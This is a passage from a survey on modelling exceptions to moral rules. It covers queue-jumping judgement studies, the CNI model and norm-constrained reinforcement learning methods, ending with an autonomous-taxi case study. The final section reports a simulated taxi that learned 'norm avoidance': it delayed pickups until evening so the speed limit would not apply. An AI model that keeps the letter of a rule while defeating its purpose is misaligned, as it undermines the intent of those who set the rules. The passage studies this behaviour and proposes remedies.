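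Kwon and colleagues fitted the average judgements for 39 maps using universalization, welfare, inequality and two measures of harm. The correlation between the fitted and actual judgements was 0.89. It fell to 0.84 without universalization and to 0.83 without the number of places that others lost in the queue. Universalization therefore helps, but only about as much as this simple count. The model has five predictors and nobody tested it on new maps, so 0.89 probably overstates how well it would predict them. A single network for everyone would also hide differences between participants. Universalization was a significant predictor for 64% of participants, loss of places for 59% and total welfare for 51%.

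The 2023 study also found a problem with asking people to universalize. Their answers for the same map changed depending on how one player's departure from the line turned out. They seem to have judged the imaginary case partly by what they had just watched. Participants in the questionnaire study may have done something similar, since each person gave both the universalization rating and the judgement.

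Unlike the questionnaire, the games make it possible to calculate the effects of an act before anyone judges it. They are good evidence that people consider what a queue is for. But no player in them is diabetic or about to miss a flight, so they provide little evidence about when one person's need is great enough to override the queue.

### Separating norms, consequences and inaction

In all these studies, the rule forbids doing something, so a person who answers "not OK" might be defending the rule or might prefer that people leave things as they are. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model in 2017 to separate these two attitudes from each other and from concern about consequences.

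Each moral dilemma in their experiments has four versions, because a norm either forbids or requires the act, and the act does either more good than harm or more harm than good. C is the probability that consequences determine the answer. N is the probability that the norm determines it if consequences do not, and I is the probability of choosing inaction if neither does.

| The norm | Benefits compared with costs | Probability of acting |
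|---|---|---|
| forbids the act | greater | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| forbids the act | smaller | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| requires the act | greater | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| requires the act | smaller | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

Suppose a group chooses to act in 51%, 21%, 86% and 56% of cases, in the order of the table. Subtracting the second row from the first gives C = 0.3. Subtracting the first from the third gives (1 − C)N = 0.35, so N = 0.5. The second row then gives I = 0.4. A traditional dilemma, such as whether to kill one person to save five, uses only the first row, where the 51% could come from strong concern about consequences, weak attachment to the norm or a general readiness to act.

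The equations can also turn out to be wrong. They require the fourth row to be exactly C less than the third, so better consequences must increase acting by the same amount whether the norm forbids or requires the act.

In the 2017 experiments, giving people a second mental task increased their preference for inaction and did not reliably weaken their sensitivity to consequences. This fits poorly with the usual dual-process theory, which predicts that distraction will interfere with slow thinking about harms and benefits. Women in the experiments were on average more sensitive to norms than men, and people with stronger psychopathic traits were less sensitive to them.

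Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin criticized the model in 2020 because participants may disagree with the experimenters about which norm applies or whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and the model then treats this disagreement as a lack of sensitivity. Gawronski and colleagues defended the model in a reply the same year. The equations also place consequences before norms. If norms came first, the figures in the example would give N = 0.35 and C = 0.46, so the original estimates alone don't show that this group cares more about norms.

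The objection about disagreement would arise with queues, where 46% of people think someone may skip the line to wash their hands and 54% think not. Applying the model would also require stories in which a norm obliges someone to go to the front, such as a steward whose job is to take a sick passenger there.

### Language models and later theories

*When to Make Exceptions*, the 2022 study whose queue stories appeared earlier, tested whether language models could predict such judgements. The most successful method was to ask a model a series of questions about the rule, its purpose and who would gain or lose, and then ask for a verdict. It scored 6.2 points higher on F1 than the existing models in the comparison. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest.

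Researchers have since asked how a person or a machine chooses between following a rule and thinking harder. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman, proposes that an ideal moral judgement is one that rational bargainers would agree to. Because negotiating every encounter would take too long, people use rules and other short cuts to find arrangements that benefit everyone. Some researchers now want AI systems to use such short cuts to approximate agreements between people with different values.

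If this theory is right, people should follow rules when little is at stake and think harder when the stakes are high. *Resource-rational moral judgment* varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas, for both people and language models, and reports an effect in the predicted direction. This could matter for SEP-nets, which have no mechanism for choosing between a direct arrow and a path through the evaluations. A modeller could add the stakes as a scenario variable, but somebody or something would have to estimate them before deliberation begins.

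Universalization also needs shortcuts. Imagining an airport without queues requires predicting what each passenger would do while every passenger is predicting what the others will do. *How do People Universalize?* builds on the 2023 game study and compares several simpler ways to do this. The simulated players differ in how far ahead they plan and how many steps of each other's reasoning they follow.

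*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) objects that these ways of deciding may be less hierarchical than Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman suppose. People may keep to their habits and preferred kinds of judgement even when they have time to think. If so, a machine that deliberated whenever it had spare computing power would sometimes make an exception where people with as much time would keep to the rule.

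## Rules over sequences of actions

Most of the models so far evaluate one choice at a time. "Return what you borrowed" is a rule about a series of choices, since borrowing breaks no rule and neither does keeping something that is yours. Computer scientists model series of choices as Markov decision processes. In the version that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use, such a process consists of

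- a set of states the agent may be in, with the probability of starting in each
- a set of actions
- for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a plan that says what to do in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected value of

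R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

An agent that knows all the probabilities can work out such a policy in advance. Otherwise it can learn one by trial and error, through reinforcement learning.

### Why the state must record the past

A hospital robot in a corridor with a wheelchair should return the wheelchair if it was borrowed from the children's ward, but keep it if it belongs to the robot's own ward. If the state records only where the robot is and whether it has a wheelchair, these two situations are the same state. Keeping the wheelchair then earns the same reward in both, and the policy prescribes the same action. No choice of rewards can therefore make the robot return only the wheelchairs it borrowed.

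The remedy is to add an entry to the state that records whether the robot has something to return. The reward can then include a penalty for keeping a borrowed wheelchair. But each yes-or-no fact about the past doubles the number of states. If the state included the whole history, the robot would never meet the same state twice and could learn very little from experience.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives a good example of the problem with policies that lack memory. A drone ought to visit a checkpoint, after which it could take a faster route to the north. Its policy has to prescribe the same action at a given place before and after the visit, so the drone cannot switch routes, and the policy that visits the checkpoint performs badly.

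Markov decision processes do have one advantage for moral rules, which is that a policy specifies what to do in every state, including states the agent can reach only by doing wrong. The same paper tests a contrary-to-duty obligation by forcing the drone to go the wrong way and checking what it ought to do from there.

### A penalty, a limit or a strict priority

Once the state contains enough information to detect violations, there are three common ways to make an agent avoid them.

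- Penalty: subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each violation.
- Limit: maximize the reward among policies whose expected number of violations is no higher than some limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process.
- Lexicographic order: minimize expected violations, and use the reward only to break ties.

Suppose policy A earns 10 and never breaks the rule, while policy B earns 20 and always breaks it once. The agent may also choose between them at random.

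| Method | What the agent does | Average reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 10 | B | 20 | 1 |
| Penalty above 10 | A | 10 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.1 | B one time in ten, otherwise A | 11 | 0.1 |
| Lexicographic order | A | 10 | 0 |

The penalty works like the violation penalty discussed earlier. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) raises the familiar objection that a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty.

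The limit produces the strangest behaviour, since if B is jumping the queue for profit, the consultant may do it on a random tenth of her trips, although she has no better excuse on those trips than on the others. A limit like this makes sense for pollution, where the total is what matters, but it is a poor model of an exception to a moral rule, because choosing trips at random does not justify jumping the queue on them.

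Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain this using the axioms of expected utility theory. Under the Independence axiom, if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and some third option is better than the same lottery with B in place of A. The limit violates this axiom. It ranks A above B because B breaks the rule too often, but it ranks a lottery with a nine-in-ten chance of A and a one-in-ten chance of B above the same lottery with A in place of B. The lottery that includes B stays within the limit and earns 11 on average, while the other is simply A and earns 10.

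A limit can also make the right action in one situation depend on how often the agent faces a different one. Suppose that on half of all days the agent cannot avoid a 0.2 chance of a violation. Those days use up the whole limit of 0.1, so the agent must choose A on every other day. If the unavoidable risk disappeared, the agent could choose B on a fifth of those other days.

A lexicographic order violates only the continuity axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if the discount factors are below 1 and the process is finite, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, as with an ordinary reward. As before, the order ranks the options even when a filter, here a limit of zero, would reject them all.

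Their theorem assumes Memorylessness, which means that an earlier event either leaves the ranking of possible futures unchanged or makes all of them equally good. Borrowing a wheelchair violates this assumption because it reverses the ranking: keeping the wheelchair is normally better than taking it to the children's ward, but after borrowing it is worse. Treating "keeps a borrowed wheelchair" and "keeps its own wheelchair" as different events restores Memorylessness, but this is another way of recording the past.

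Shakerinava and colleagues also develop a simpler version for safety, with one kind of outcome that is worse than any chance of losing reward. Every policy then has two numbers, the probability of avoiding that outcome and the expected reward if the agent avoids it. This version suits a robot that might kill someone, but it doesn't suit most moral rules, because the model treats all further events as equally good once that outcome has happened. A robot that had broken the rule would have no reason to make amends.

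### What rewards cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state, the action and the next state, cannot express every task. Many researchers in reinforcement learning have assumed that a suitable reward can express any goal. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. Each allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

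An example with two choices shows why. An officer at the airport decides whether to let one late passenger through, and then decides about another. The officer must either let both through or refuse both. Suppose the state does not record the first decision, and let c be the reward for letting the second passenger through and d the reward for refusing.

1. Letting both through must be better than letting only the first through, so c > d.
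2. Refusing both must be better than refusing only the first, so d > c.

If the state does not record the first decision, no reward can express the rule that the second decision must match it, because the reward would have to meet two contradictory conditions. Abel and colleagues use an equivalent example with two states and two actions, in which the agent must take each action exactly once. If the state does record the first decision, a reward can express the rule by depending on whether the second decision matches the first.

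Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or determines that none exists. But even when a reward can express the task in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. This matters for moral rules because people expect the same rule to apply in different environments, such as different airports.

Skalse and Abate set a stricter test, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because an agent in a complicated environment will probably not find the optimal policy. If the task is only to follow one particular policy that always does the same thing in the same state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They then prove three kinds of limits.

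When there are several objectives, such as avoiding violations and earning reward, a single reward can rank policies correctly only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Except in trivial cases, this excludes lexicographic orders and limits on violations. To see why a large penalty cannot stand in for a lexicographic order, add a policy that does nothing, earning 0 without violations. With a penalty of 1,000, choosing A 999 times in 1,000 and B otherwise scores

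10.01 − (0.001 × 1,000) = 9.01,

which beats doing nothing. The lexicographic order ranks it below doing nothing, because it carries some chance of a violation. A larger penalty would only require a smaller chance of B. In this case the penalty seems to give the more sensible ranking, since the alternative is a useless agent, so the theorem should not by itself persuade anybody to adopt a lexicographic order.

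Rewards are also limited in the attitudes to risk they can represent. A cautious person may prefer a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists represent this caution by applying a curved function to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no reward can reproduce a curved function of another reward's total. A reward also cannot express a rule that makes each repeated offence worse than the last, unless the state counts the offences.

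Their third kind of task is modal: it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A moral version would be a rule against taking a borrowed wheelchair anywhere you could not bring it back from. For any one environment, a modeller can penalise each place from which return is impossible. But no single reward works in every environment, because those places depend on where the doors and lifts are. Recording the past in the state does not help here.

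### Rules in temporal logic

Instead of translating a rule into rewards by hand, a modeller can state it in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Gp means that p is true at every step from now on, and Fp that p is true at some step. The rule about borrowing becomes

G(borrow → F return),

which means that whenever the robot borrows something, it returns it at some point.

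A program can turn such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads what is true at each step and stores only what matters for the rule. Here it needs two states, "nothing to return" and "something to return". Pairing each state of the decision process with a state of the automaton gives the robot the memory it needs.

Under this formula, a robot that operates forever can delay returning the wheelchair for any length of time without breaking the rule, because it could still return it later. To limit the delay, the modeller can add a deadline or use a version of the logic for finite sequences, in which the robot must return the wheelchair by the end of the sequence.

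Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, used temporal logic for rules that conflict. Their agent may suspend a rule for one or more steps, and each step costs an amount that depends on the rule's weight. It looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. They simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot with four rules:

- keep the rooms clean (weight 1)
- do not interrupt people who are talking (weight 5)
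- do not get damaged (weight 200)
- do not injure people or let them be injured (weight 40,000).

In one scenario, broken glass is on the floor, and vacuuming it up would damage the robot. A person in the next room has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each step. Leaving the glass for a single step would carry a penalty of 1 + (40,000 × 0.125) = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up, which carries a penalty of 200.

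In another, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and will probably still be talking when it arrives. It can then leave the glass on the floor forever. With γ = 0.99, this costs

(5 × 0.99 × 0.8) + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96.

The robot therefore interrupts the call and leaves the glass. Nobody had to write "unless there is broken glass" into the rule about interrupting, and the model can output a list of the rules the robot suspended.

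But the robot's choice depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, the penalty for a room that stays dirty forever is 200 instead of 100, and the warning brings the total to 203.98. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable, and it is hard to see why the discount factor should decide whether to interrupt a phone call. Their method also requires the agent to know all the probabilities in advance, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of rules.

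### Keeping the rules apart from the task

Research on ethical decision-making over time usually counts behaviour as ethical if it follows a set of rules, according to *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023). Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein built planners on this basis in *Ethically compliant sequential decision making* (2021). A moral principle, separate from the task's rewards, determines which whole policies are acceptable, and the planner looks for the best of these. In the example with A and B, a principle that forbids all violations reduces the reward by 20 − 10 = 10. This lost reward measures the rule's effect on the robot's owner, but not its value to the people it protects.

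*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also separates the two, for rules about the order of actions. Its example is a care robot that must help someone shower, make their breakfast and remind them to take medication. The robot earns more reward by finishing quickly, but on most days breakfast should follow the shower, and medication should follow breakfast unless the person is fasting. Designing a single reward that balances speed against all these conditions is much harder than rewarding speed alone.

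Emery Neufeld and colleagues instead gave the learning agent a supervisor that reasons about rules. The supervisor in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a defeasible deontic logic, which resembles Horty's defaults. The logic has defeasible rules, undercutting defeaters, and strict rules, which have no exceptions. Some norms classify things, for example by specifying which objects count as a white fence, and others impose obligations. A theorem prover uses the facts about a state to work out which obligations apply.

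In Neufeld's later learning method, as Alcaraz describes it, the agent estimates the expected reward and expected violations for each action. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward among those with acceptably few expected violations. One test used a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when an orange ghost is next to it.

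More recent work by the same group uses restraining bolts, which combine violation conditions in temporal logic with penalties. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan applied them in case studies with exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations and obligations about time. The weights had to be found by trial and error, which made it hard to rank one norm above another, and any change to the norms meant retraining the agent. Their 2025 paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, addresses both problems by treating each norm as a separate objective.

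### A taxi that learns exceptions

Alcaraz's 2026 system lets several parties argue about whether a rule applies. In the main example, an autonomous taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis may stop briefly for passengers, which defeats the rule. The police model contains the counterargument that this exception does not hold when a parking space is nearby.

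The program settles the dispute by accepting every argument that no other argument attacks, rejecting the arguments that those attack, and repeating the process with the arguments that remain. If there is a parking space nearby, the exception fails and the rule applies. If there is no space and no other objection, the taxi may stop. The parking space has the same effect as the airport's lane for late passengers.

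During training, the taxi receives a signal from the program whenever it breaks a rule that still applies. The taxi then estimates the reward and violations for each action. Here is Alcaraz's illustration for a passenger waiting near a parking space, where the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 | 40 | 0 |
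| Drive on at 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 | 80 | 1 |

The taxi chooses lexicographically, so it drives on at 50 and picks up the passenger at the parking space.

Exact ties in expected violations are rare, and errors in the learned estimates make them rarer still. Alcaraz therefore offers a version with a tolerance. Suppose a third policy joins A and B, earning 15 with 0.2 expected violations. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent treats A and the third policy as equally compliant and chooses the third for its higher reward. With a tolerance, unlike a limit, the agent doesn't randomize. But the tolerance applies afresh at every decision, so small risks can again accumulate, and ten decisions could allow three expected violations.

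Alcaraz tested the system in a simulated town of ten by ten squares, with rules against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a rule. On another map, a version that allowed one violation took a short cut across the pavement.

These experiments are small, and Alcaraz wrote the exceptions in advance. The thesis also presents an algorithm for extracting such arguments from data. After training, the taxi runs without the arguments and keeps only its estimates of reward and violations. It then has no record of why a rule applied, although investigators could reconnect the models after an accident to find out.

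### Exceptions that the agent brings about

In one version of the town, waiting carried no penalty until the passenger was on board. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and the speed limit did not apply to late taxis. The taxi learned to wait until evening before picking up its passenger, and then drove fast. It earned the maximum of 140.5 points with no violations.

Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for complying with the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people seem to have adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed to go outside. Similarly, the Pac-Man player gains by moving next to an orange ghost, because it is then allowed to eat the ghost and collect the points.

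The same problem arises in the airport example. A traveller might sit in a café until twenty minutes before her flight and then ask to go to the front. She has as little time left as someone whose train broke down, so a model based only on the time until the flight must treat them alike. A traveller can therefore always obtain the exception by delaying on purpose.

Alcaraz proposes holding an agent responsible for lifting a rule if it chose an action that made this more likely than another available action would have. The agent remembers this and ranks its later options by

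1. fewest violations
2. fewest acts against rules that it was itself responsible for lifting
3. highest reward.

The traveller from the café must then wait her turn and miss her flight, while the one whose train broke down may go to the front. A second version adds two criteria that come before the reward, first reaching as many goals as possible and then complying even with rules that no longer apply. Under this version, the traveller whose train broke down would use the lane for late passengers if it were open.

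Both versions are too harsh on a traveller who is late because she stopped to help someone who had collapsed. She could have walked past, so she counts as responsible for her lateness. A third version excuses her if stopping was the best way to reach another of her goals and she could reach that goal without breaking any rules or acting against a rule she had lifted. But the designer has to list the goals. If having coffee is one of them, the traveller from the café may also have an excuse, whether she wanted the coffee or the place at the front.
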